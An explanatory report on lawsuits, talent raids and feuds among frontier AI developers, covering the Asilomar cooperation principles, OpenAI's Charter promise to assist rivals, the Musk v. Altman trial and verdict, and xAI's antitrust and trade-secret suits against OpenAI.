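# Lawsuits, Talent Raids and Public Feuds Among Frontier AI Developers

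## The promise to cooperate and the companies that made it

The few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are known as frontier developers. The five that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which he later folded into his rocket company SpaceX (court papers from 2026 call it SpaceXAI). Since 2024 these companies have sued each other, hired away each other's researchers with very large pay packages, attacked each other in public and cut off rivals' access to their products. In this report, a hostile act is any such move by one developer against another.

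Companies in other industries also sue each other, hire away each other's staff and feud in public, and few people find it strange. It is stranger among AI developers because several of the people involved had earlier signed a promise to cooperate. They feared that a race to build very powerful AI would leave too little time to make it safe. The idea of cooperating has recently returned. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside on safety, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026).

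### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, gathered more than a hundred researchers, executives and academics at Asilomar, the California conference grounds where scientists had met in 1975 to discuss limits on biotechnology. The participants debated draft principles for AI in small groups, and the organisers then polled everyone on each version. The institute reports that at least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

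Two of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern how developers treat each other. Principle 4 is that AI researchers and developers should have "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency". Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Together they are a clear early statement of what can be called the cooperative norm, the shared expectation that AI developers will work together on safety, even when they must give something up to do so, and will not cut corners to get ahead.

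Principle 5 is narrow. A company can race a rival to market, undercut its prices and hire its best staff without violating the principle, as long as it does not skimp on safety to get ahead. Principle 4 is broader because it calls for a culture of trust, which seems unlikely to survive years of litigation. Neither principle has an enforcement mechanism. The text does not define corner-cutting or give anyone the job of checking for it.

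GeekWire reported at the launch that more than 800 people had signed, including Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also reportedly signed. It is less certain that Altman did. GeekWire did not name him, and the Charter that OpenAI published a year later is better evidence of his commitment. The signatures are limited evidence of commitment in any case, because anybody could easily add a name to the web page, where the count now stands at 5,720.

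Even some supporters doubted that the norm would hold. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quoted Musk, who endorsed the principles that year, as saying, "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." Susan Craw, a professor of AI, told Conn that cooperation would be hard to police unless people accepted the principle. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought the field would have to build a cooperative culture before it could expect anyone to avoid a race. Conn also asked how rival teams could check each other's safety work without giving away trade secrets, a difficulty that has since ended up in court.

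### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI went further than the Asilomar signers. In its Charter, which dates from April 2018 according to Willison (2026), it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. OpenAI defines AGI there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The details would depend on case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

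Suppose two projects are each about a year from AGI, and the leader would like to spend six extra months on testing. The other project may overtake it in that time, so the leader is tempted to skip the tests, and the project behind is tempted to skip its own to catch up. If the project behind instead drops out and lends its staff and computers to the leader, the leader can take its six months. In its Charter, OpenAI said it was worried about this kind of late-stage race, "without time for adequate safety precautions".

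The commitment is weak, however, because OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and how close it is to building AGI. If OpenAI's leaders think the people running the other company are reckless or dishonest, OpenAI can keep competing without breaking its word. The clause therefore protects against a race only with a rival that OpenAI already trusts. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, so the clause would take effect only after the rest of OpenAI's strategy had failed.

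The clause led to a dispute within about a year. In 2019 OpenAI negotiated a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. This account comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. In his telling, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

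This account calls for some caution because Tech Brew, summarising the same investigation, traces the story of the clause to the notes of Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's closest competitor. The Charter also does not mention a merger. OpenAI could in principle have stopped competing and sent help without merging with anyone, so a veto over mergers did not cancel the promise outright, but it did let an outside investor block the most complete way of keeping it. The evidence is firmer that one of the people who cared most about the clause came away believing that Altman had misled him about it.

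OpenAI was still citing the clause in early 2023, when its post *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways the company's structure gave it good incentives. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

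It is unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the clause. On 26 April 2026 the company published a new statement of its principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to step aside is not among them. In the closest passage, Altman says he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not specify what would trigger this collaboration or commit OpenAI to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

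OpenAI has not repealed its promise to cooperate. In June 2026 its website still carried the Charter, including the clause that contains the promise. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that grew out of opposition to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the restructuring, one of which requires the new corporation to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. A rival presumably could not enforce that condition. In September 2026 the campaign asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission, due about a year after the restructuring, to confirm that it remains committed to the promise and to describe what it has done to prepare. The request suggests that OpenAI had not made its position clear.

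The clause's condition is also more likely to be met than it was in 2018. Desmarais put Anthropic's valuation in April 2026 at $800 billion, on a par with OpenAI's, so at least one rival could now plausibly reach AGI first. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and credited competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Companies could share standards and still compete, whereas the Charter's clause called for one of them to stop competing.

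### Former colleagues

Most of the people in these disputes once worked together. Musk, Altman, Sutskever, Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Musk left the board in 2018 and later sued, claiming that OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI after falling out with Altman over his candour and how seriously to take the danger of AI, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk launched xAI in 2023, a few months after signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI, as Fortune (2023) noted. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Google DeepMind and Meta have separate roots. DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Meta had run its own AI research for years before it formed a group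 in 2025 to work on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.

The feuds may be personal, and so a poor guide to how AI companies in general behave. Musk and Altman, or Amodei and Altman, might be at odds in any business. But former colleagues also know more about each other than ordinary competitors do. Amodei's doubts about Altman's word come from years in the same company, which makes them harder to dispel with a public statement. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) argues that the schism between OpenAI and Anthropic has also fed a race towards ever more powerful models, the outcome the Charter was meant to avoid.

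Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that when OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, it approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. The idea did not get far. The board proposed the merger to persuade Amodei to take Altman's job, so the episode is little evidence of whether either company would step aside for the other on safety grounds.

The rivals agreed in public that the technology is dangerous. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Sutskever and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the statement created no obligations to competitors, and a person could sign it while believing that the best way to reduce the risk was to build the technology before the others did.

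### Three kinds of trust

People often trust someone in one respect but not in another, so saying that these companies trust or distrust each other is too vague. Three kinds of trust matter here.

Trust in promises is the belief that a rival will do what it has promised. If two neighbours agree to split the cost of a fence and one pays the builder in full, she is trusting the other to pay his half. Trust in statements is the belief that a rival describes its own conduct and plans truthfully, as when somebody buys a used car on the seller's word that it has never been in a crash. Trust with secrets is the belief that a rival will not exploit confidential information it obtains, as when a family gives its alarm code to a cleaner who also works next door. A rival may deserve one kind of trust but not another, like a car dealer who honours every warranty but lies about the mileage.

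OpenAI's clause would depend on all three. Before stepping aside, OpenAI would have to believe the other project's claims about its progress and safety work. It would then have to hand over some of its most valuable technical knowledge and, having given up its own chance, trust the leader to spend the time gained on safety. A failure at any of these points would be enough to make a sensible board refuse.

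Each kind of hostile act therefore needs testing against all three kinds of trust, and the results may differ. A lawsuit over stolen files bears mainly on trust with secrets. An executive who accuses a competitor of lying about safety attacks trust in the competitor's statements, whether or not the accusation is fair. A huge pay offer to a rival's researcher may break no promise and involve no falsehood, but a researcher who accepts it takes a good deal of knowledge to the new employer. It also matters whether the act created distrust or only revealed existing distrust, which is often difficult to tell among people with this much shared history.

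Open hostility could mean that the cooperative norm has failed, or only that the companies compete. If they merely compete, their fights should be about staff, customers and money, and they should still be able to work together on safety. If the norm has failed, companies should be cutting corners on safety to keep up, abandoning safety promises because a rival has done so, or refusing joint safety work because of who is asking. The norm could also survive in the modest form of Principle 5, with companies sharing standards and test results, while the feuds weaken the much greater trust that an agreement to slow down together might require.

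## Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI

For more than two years, Musk has asked courts to hold OpenAI to promises he says its founders made while he was funding it. His main case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. In May the jury found that he had sued too late, so the trial did not determine whether OpenAI had broken those promises. Musk's companies have brought two more suits against OpenAI. A federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret case in June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). An antitrust case over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone was still open in September.

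### How the main case reached trial

Musk first sued OpenAI in California state court in February 2024, claiming that it had strayed from its nonprofit mission. He withdrew that suit in June (*OpenAI just dropped new Elon Musk receipts*) and sued again in federal court on 5 August. By November 2024, his complaint contained 26 claims, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft had become a defendant, and xAI had joined Musk as a plaintiff.

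Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases, the first on Musk's donations and the second on everything else, including antitrust claims and OpenAI's own claims against Musk. OpenAI asked her to throw out the first-phase claims without a trial, which a judge can do when there is no real dispute about the facts that matter. She refused in January 2026. FindLaw's copy of the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* is the best single source on the case because it mostly describes events that neither side disputes.

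Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, mostly through quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office space, paid until September 2020. Days before jury selection, he dropped his fraud claims, leaving claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped with the breach.

A charitable trust arises when somebody gives money for a specific charitable purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, rather than to a charity's general funds. Musk said he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source, meaning that it would publish its technology for others to use. OpenAI replied that he had given the money outright for its general mission. The unjust enrichment claim was that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had unfairly kept benefits gained at Musk's expense. Brockman revealed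 at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Few people could have brought this case, because state attorneys general usually enforce charitable trusts. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025. OpenAI argued that a donor had no right to sue, especially one who had given through donor-advised funds, accounts in which a sponsor such as Fidelity or Vanguard legally owns the money and the donor only recommends where it should go. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments, so Musk could sue as a donor. A rival such as Anthropic or Google could not have sued on the same grounds.

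Dropping the fraud claims simplified the case but removed the most direct test of whether Altman and Brockman had lied to Musk. In January the judge had found enough evidence to put that question to a jury. The charitable trust claim did not require an answer, because people can break the terms of a gift without having lied about them.

### What the founders told each other

OpenAI's founders feared a rival from the start, and in 2015 they agreed that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. They also agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement", that OpenAI would seek to open source its technology for the public benefit, and that it would not exist for anyone's private gain.

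By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that AGI would probably need more capital than donors would give. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever appeared to favour adding a for-profit company. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would be its "cash cow". On 20 September he lost patience and emailed the others, telling them either to do something on their own or to continue as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for Musk.

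Brockman's private notes are harder for OpenAI to explain. In September he wrote that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon", and asked what would take him to $1 billion. In November, after a meeting with Musk, he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because that would have been a lie if they became a B-corp (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) three months later. He predicted that Musk would correctly say they had not been honest with him. He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk.

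OpenAI answered in January 2026 that Musk had quoted the notes selectively. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) argues that both sides had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit would be the next phase, and it reproduces remarks in which Musk discussed moving from a nonprofit to a B-corp or an ordinary corporation. Musk was plainly willing to consider a commercial structure, as OpenAI argues, but that does not explain why Brockman thought that he and his colleagues were being less than honest. The notes are also better evidence than testimony given nine years later, though they are one man's thoughts and record his doubts as well as his plans. OpenAI did not form its for-profit arm until September 2018, about ten months after the November entries, and announced it in March 2019.

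The founders also fought about control. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded it and stopped the funding when they refused. Altman said the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk said he left after the others decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of the equity. That account is in tension with a claim that his gifts required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit.

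In March 2018 Altman shared plans for a commercial venture with Microsoft, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no stake in Musk's version of events, so his reaction is some evidence that an informed outsider would have understood OpenAI's original promise much as Musk later described it. The email does little to show what Musk himself knew at the time.

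### The trial and the calendar

The trial lasted three weeks. Musk testified for three days, and the jury also heard from Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and two former directors who had voted to remove Altman in 2023. Musk's lawyers spent hours on that removal to cast doubt on Altman's integrity. Two weeks in, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no decisive evidence had emerged, and Gonzalez Rogers said that the case would depend on whom the jurors believed.

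The nine jurors were an advisory jury. Claims such as breach of trust fall under equity, a branch of law in which a judge normally decides but may ask a jury for a non-binding opinion. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding as her own. She said she had always intended to accept the verdict and that substantial evidence supported it, according to Michigan Public (2026).

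The statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed on 5 August 2024, so the periods reached back to 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022 respectively. California's discovery rule can delay the start of these periods until the person suing discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it, so the jury had to consider what Musk knew and when. The table combines the events in the judge's January order with Musk's explanations, including those from his testimony that Finet reports in *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*.

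| Date | What happened | Musk's explanation or response |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk began to suspect that the others were swindling him | Altman and Brockman reassured him |
| August 2018 | Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit arm | He did not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced the for-profit arm, and Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it | OpenAI capped investors' returns, so he saw no reason to sue |
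| September 2020 | Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI | Altman told him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit |
| 5 August 2021 | Cut-off for the charitable trust claim | |
| 5 August 2022 | Cut-off for the unjust enrichment claim | |
| Late 2022 to January 2023 | Microsoft prepared and then made a $10 billion investment | He says this was when he realised what had happened |

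Musk's best argument was that OpenAI changed gradually and that the breach was complete only in 2023. The terms of Microsoft's investments give this some support. Microsoft could earn up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019. It could earn up to $60 billion on the $10 billion it invested in 2023, but this cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate the cap would double in about four years, so it would not limit Microsoft's profits for long. There is also no evidence that Altman told Musk how high the original cap was or told him that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

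The jurors evidently thought that Musk had known enough anyway. He had publicly complained about Microsoft in September 2020, nearly a year before the earlier cut-off. If he already thought then that an investor had captured the charity, the 2023 deal seems to have added only a larger investment.

### The price Musk put on the broken promise

Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, was an hour into his testimony when the clerk interrupted to announce the verdict. Wazzan had traced $134 billion of value to Musk's donations, roughly 3,500 times what Musk gave. The sum measures the defendants' alleged gains rather than Musk's losses. In a January court filing, Musk's side had put OpenAI's gains at between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion and Microsoft's at between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion. The number in the headlines was the top of the combined range, about $134 billion.

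Coverage of the verdict gave other totals. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, used $150 billion, while Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* put the claim at more than $180 billion. It is unclear what the extra money covers. Wazzan's figure is the best supported because it was based on a calculation and presented in court, but the judge never ruled on whether the calculation was sound.

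Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs and OpenAI's for-profit conversion reversed. Shortly before the trial, he changed his request so that any damages would go to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026).

### What the verdict left open

The jurors needed to answer only two of the verdict form's eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke its terms, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unfairly. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it was filed too late, so the jurors did not decide whether Microsoft knew it was helping to break a promise.

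The jury did not reach OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence either, which lets a court refuse to help a plaintiff who has himself behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI's argument concerned Musk's own hiring from the nonprofit. Tesla recruited the researcher Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI in 2017, while Musk was still OpenAI's co-chair. A donor who takes a charity's best researchers for his own company gets less sympathy when he complains that others took its assets, although the sums are hardly comparable. Musk also admitted on the stand that xAI had "partly" used distillation on OpenAI's models. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, and Musk called it a general practice among AI companies.

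William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters that the verdict was substantive and showed that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. That overstated the finding, since a jury can conclude that Musk waited too long without deciding why he waited. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality". That is not quite fair either, because the decision on timing depended on whether the jurors believed his account of when he learned the truth, and all nine rejected it.

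### A safety promise or a weapon against a competitor

The best case for the suit is that someone had to hold OpenAI to its founding commitments, which had helped it raise money and recruit staff. The founders had argued that a nonprofit would be safer because, without investors to repay, it would have less reason to hurry. Twelve former OpenAI employees told the court in April 2025 that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. The suit also made Brockman's notes and Scott's email public, which no regulator had done. Musk asked for the damages to go to the charity, so he was at least not seeking to profit from them directly.

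This argument is weaker than it looks, because neither of Musk's two conditions was about safety. An open-source company can be reckless, and publishing a very capable model can be more dangerous than keeping it private. The remedies he sought would not have required OpenAI to test its models more carefully or release them more slowly. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the risk of AI causing human extinction was outside the scope of the trial. If Musk had won, OpenAI would have been poorer and perhaps leaderless. That might have slowed it down, but it would not have made xAI, Google or Anthropic slower or more careful.

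Much of the evidence about motive also favours OpenAI. Musk sued after ChatGPT had succeeded and after he had started xAI, which was also a plaintiff. When he saw in 2022 that investors had valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he texted Altman that he had provided almost all of the early funding and called the valuation a "bait and switch". He sounds like an early investor who feels cheated of his share. The text predates xAI by a few months, so his grievance did not begin with the rivalry. Jeremy Kahn, a Fortune journalist whom Goldman quotes, had long assumed that suing served Musk's purpose whether or not he won.

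On a web page about the dispute, OpenAI calls Musk's suits baseless and attributes them to jealousy and a wish to derail a competitor. "Baseless" is too strong, because the judge twice refused to dismiss the case, finding that jurors could reasonably disagree about the facts. Musk probably wanted both to punish a betrayal and to damage a competitor, but the evidence doesn't show clearly how much each motive mattered. His motive would matter less if the remedy had served safety regardless of who asked for it.

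### The bid and the counterclaims

In February 2025, six months into the federal case, a group of investors led by Musk offered about $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI's board rejected the offer within days. OpenAI was planning a restructuring in which the nonprofit would give up control in exchange for a stake in the business, so that control had to be valued. A large outside bid makes it harder to set a low value. Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI called off its conversion.

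OpenAI (2025) responded to the suit on 9 April 2025 with two counterclaims against Musk, for unfair competition and for interference with prospective economic advantage, which means wrongfully disrupting business relationships that would probably have brought in money. OpenAI called Musk's bid a sham and part of a campaign to slow it down to benefit his own company.

Musk's offer to withdraw suggests that he cared more about stopping the conversion than about owning the assets. But stopping the conversion was also the declared aim of his lawsuit, so the offer does not prove that the bid was a sham. The nonprofit eventually received about a quarter of the restructured company. At the $852 billion valuation OPB reported in May 2026, that stake would be worth more than $200 billion, over twice what Musk had offered, although OpenAI was worth far less when he made the bid. The verdict did not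 settle the counterclaims or Musk's antitrust and false advertising claims, which belong to the second phase of the case.

### The appeal

Musk announced within a day that he would appeal the verdict to the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he argued that the verdict set a precedent for looting charities. That is an exaggeration, because a ruling that one donor sued too late does not permit anyone to take a charity's assets.

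Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk's appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and these include the date on which Musk knew enough to sue. He would probably do better to argue a point of law, for instance that the limitations period should restart when a gradual breach enters a major new stage. There was no sign of a ruling on the appeal by early December 2026. In November OpenAI's website said "the court has affirmed" the verdict, which appears to refer to Gonzalez Rogers's own decision to adopt it.

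### ChatGPT on the iPhone

In August 2025, xAI and Musk's social network X sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. Apple had built ChatGPT into Siri and the iPhone's other AI features. Musk's companies claimed that the arrangement was exclusive and illegally shut out other chatbots, including xAI's Grok. According to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025), xAI said it had asked for a similar integration and that Apple had refused.

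Musk's companies argued that if iPhone owners send their questions to ChatGPT by default, OpenAI gains data as well as customers. That data could help OpenAI improve its product faster than Grok and attract still more users. The companies also accused Apple of featuring ChatGPT among its recommended apps while giving rivals less prominence in the App Store.

Apple and OpenAI replied that no agreement stopped Apple from adding other chatbots. "Choosing one partner first is not unlawful," Apple told the court, according to LexisNexis, adding that iPhone owners could already reach competing chatbots through apps and browsers. This is a strong defence if Apple has described the contract accurately. Judge Mark Pittman still let the suit go ahead in November 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp’s lawsuit for now* (2025) reported that he stressed he was not judging the merits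 and would look at disputed facts later.

OpenAI argued that there were technical obstacles to putting Grok into Apple's system, and Musk's companies asked to see OpenAI's source code to disprove this. A magistrate judge denied the request, finding the code irrelevant to the antitrust claims and the request disproportionate to the case, according to 9to5Mac. The request may have been a sincere attempt to test OpenAI's claim, but it would also have given a direct competitor's legal team access to some of OpenAI's most valuable confidential material. That risk gives any developer a reason to be wary of a rival's lawsuit, even one it expects to win.

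In September 2026 SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, settled with Apple and asked to drop Apple from the case while continuing against OpenAI. AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026) reported that Pittman demanded an explanation. OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. For example, if Apple had agreed to offer Grok on the iPhone, SpaceXAI would struggle to argue that a deal with OpenAI kept Grok off it. The judge denied the motion, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).

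OpenAI must therefore defend itself against the conspiracy claim without Apple, its alleged partner, and without knowing what Apple gave up to settle. No outcome was apparent by early December. Musk's willingness to settle with Apple but not with OpenAI fits OpenAI's view that it is his real target. A simpler explanation is that Apple controls access to the iPhone and had something to offer him.

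### Promises without a contract

*Musk v. Altman* is more relevant than the Texas case to what rivals can expect of each other, because the two sides remember the same commitment differently. The Texas case has little to do with promises, since neither Apple nor OpenAI had agreed to put Grok on the iPhone. OpenAI's founders left emails and reassurances but never defined how much commercial activity a nonprofit could take on before it stopped being one. OpenAI can argue that it never abandoned the original form because it has always kept a nonprofit in its structure. Musk can point to the staff and technology that moved into the for-profit. Altman and OpenAI also deny that anybody promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever.

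Legal deadlines for suing make such disputes worse. Musk says he held off in 2019 and 2020 because profits were capped and Altman had reassured him, but the jury's verdict means he waited too long. A company that suspects a partner of drifting from a promise therefore has a reason to sue at the first sign of trouble, before the partner has had much chance to explain or change course. Gradual departures are especially hard to police, because each step may be too small to justify a lawsuit and the deadline may have passed by the time the pattern is obvious.

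The founders also gave up little by promising in 2015 to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, since it had no product or investors. Two years later they believed they could not reach AGI without far more money, and Brockman's notes suggest they knew what they had told Musk and were looking for a way out. A promise to slow down would come under similar and probably greater pressure, since the companies now have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

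Most of the distrust predates the lawsuits. In 2017, when the founders were still colleagues, Musk suspected a swindle and Brockman was writing about getting away from Musk. At trial, Musk testified to the jury that Altman had deceived him about the nonprofit, and Altman testified that Musk had abandoned OpenAI and had not kept his own promises.

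## Trade-secret suits over departing engineers

Musk's main case against OpenAI was about what its founders had promised each other. In September 2025 his company xAI separately accused OpenAI of hiring xAI's engineers and encouraging them to bring confidential code with them. Federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco dismissed the suit twice because xAI had described plenty of suspicious conduct by its former employees but very little by OpenAI. Apple has since sued OpenAI over departing Apple staff, and OpenAI has accused a former employee of taking OpenAI files to Apple.

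### What the law requires

xAI sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law that lets companies sue over stolen secrets. A company has to show that it owns a trade secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant misappropriated it. Under the U.S. Code (2021), information qualifies only if it has economic value because other people do not know it and could not easily find it out by proper means. The unpublished source code of a chatbot would normally qualify. An engineer's general skill at training models would not, even if she learned it all at one company.

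A defendant misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means such as theft. Disclosing or using a secret without the owner's consent also counts if the defendant stole it or had reason to know that someone else had. The knowledge requirement is important in hiring because a new employer often doesn't know what is on a recruit's laptop.

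Suppose a baker photographs her employer's secret recipes and then takes a job at a rival bakery. The rival is liable if its owner asked her for the recipes or accepted them knowing where they came from. It is probably also liable if she bakes from the photographs at work, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do as part of the job. If the photographs just stay on her phone, the old bakery has a case only against her.

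Some American courts accept a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, under which a company can argue that a former employee is bound to use its secrets in a similar job elsewhere. California's courts reject it. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, traces the rejection to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), where the court reasoned that the doctrine would turn ordinary employment agreements into non-compete contracts, which California does not allow. In 2010 another California court held that possessing a secret without using it is not misappropriation. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the state, so a company that loses an engineer to a rival there usually needs evidence of what the rival did.

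### Xuechen Li and the Grok code

xAI's most serious allegations concern Xuechen Li, who joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and had access to all of its technology. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reported xAI's claim that he uploaded confidential data to his personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. He also sold about $7 million of xAI stock that week, including $2.2 million on the day of the alleged upload. xAI had arranged the sales itself, and it said it had helped with the last one because it wanted to keep him.

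xAI sued Li in August 2025. In its complaint, xAI (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had taken seven years to release its first chatbot, ChatGPT, which gives some idea of what a shortcut might be worth. By then the matter was also a criminal one. Li's court filings state that on the day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched his home, his car and his hotel room and seized three phones and several computers, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary on the case. Prosecutors told him he was the subject of an investigation. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count.

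On 2 September the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) ordered Li to give xAI the passwords and keys to his devices and accounts. The order also barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe (1)* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer had conceded that the judge would issue some kind of restraining order, but worried that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself. A week later Lin ruled that Li had to answer xAI's questions under oath but could invoke his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination question by question.

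Li denies wrongdoing. xAI's case against him was still active on 15 June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026), so no trial had yet determined whether he stole anything. The restraining order implies that Judge Lin thought xAI was likely to win, but that judgement was preliminary, and Li's lawyer did not contest the order as a whole.

### The complaint against OpenAI

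xAI sued OpenAI itself on 24 September 2025. It claimed that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" to get at its confidential information, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit (2)* (2025). It said OpenAI had singled out Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, because they could reach its source code, and had offered them a lot of money to steal it.

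The evidence for this was circumstantial. Li and Fraiture both talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, around the time they allegedly copied files. xAI said the recruiter sent Li a link, which it believed led to a cloud storage location, and that he uploaded the source code the next day. It also believed that Li shared secrets in a presentation to OpenAI on 13 July, during his recruitment.

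OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), filed on 2 October, replied that the link led to paperwork on pay and benefits. It noted that xAI had accused Li of uploading the code to his own account, not to OpenAI's link. According to xAI itself, Fraiture had deleted his copies before he started work at OpenAI. The motion also said the evidence would show "unequivocally" that the presentation never happened.

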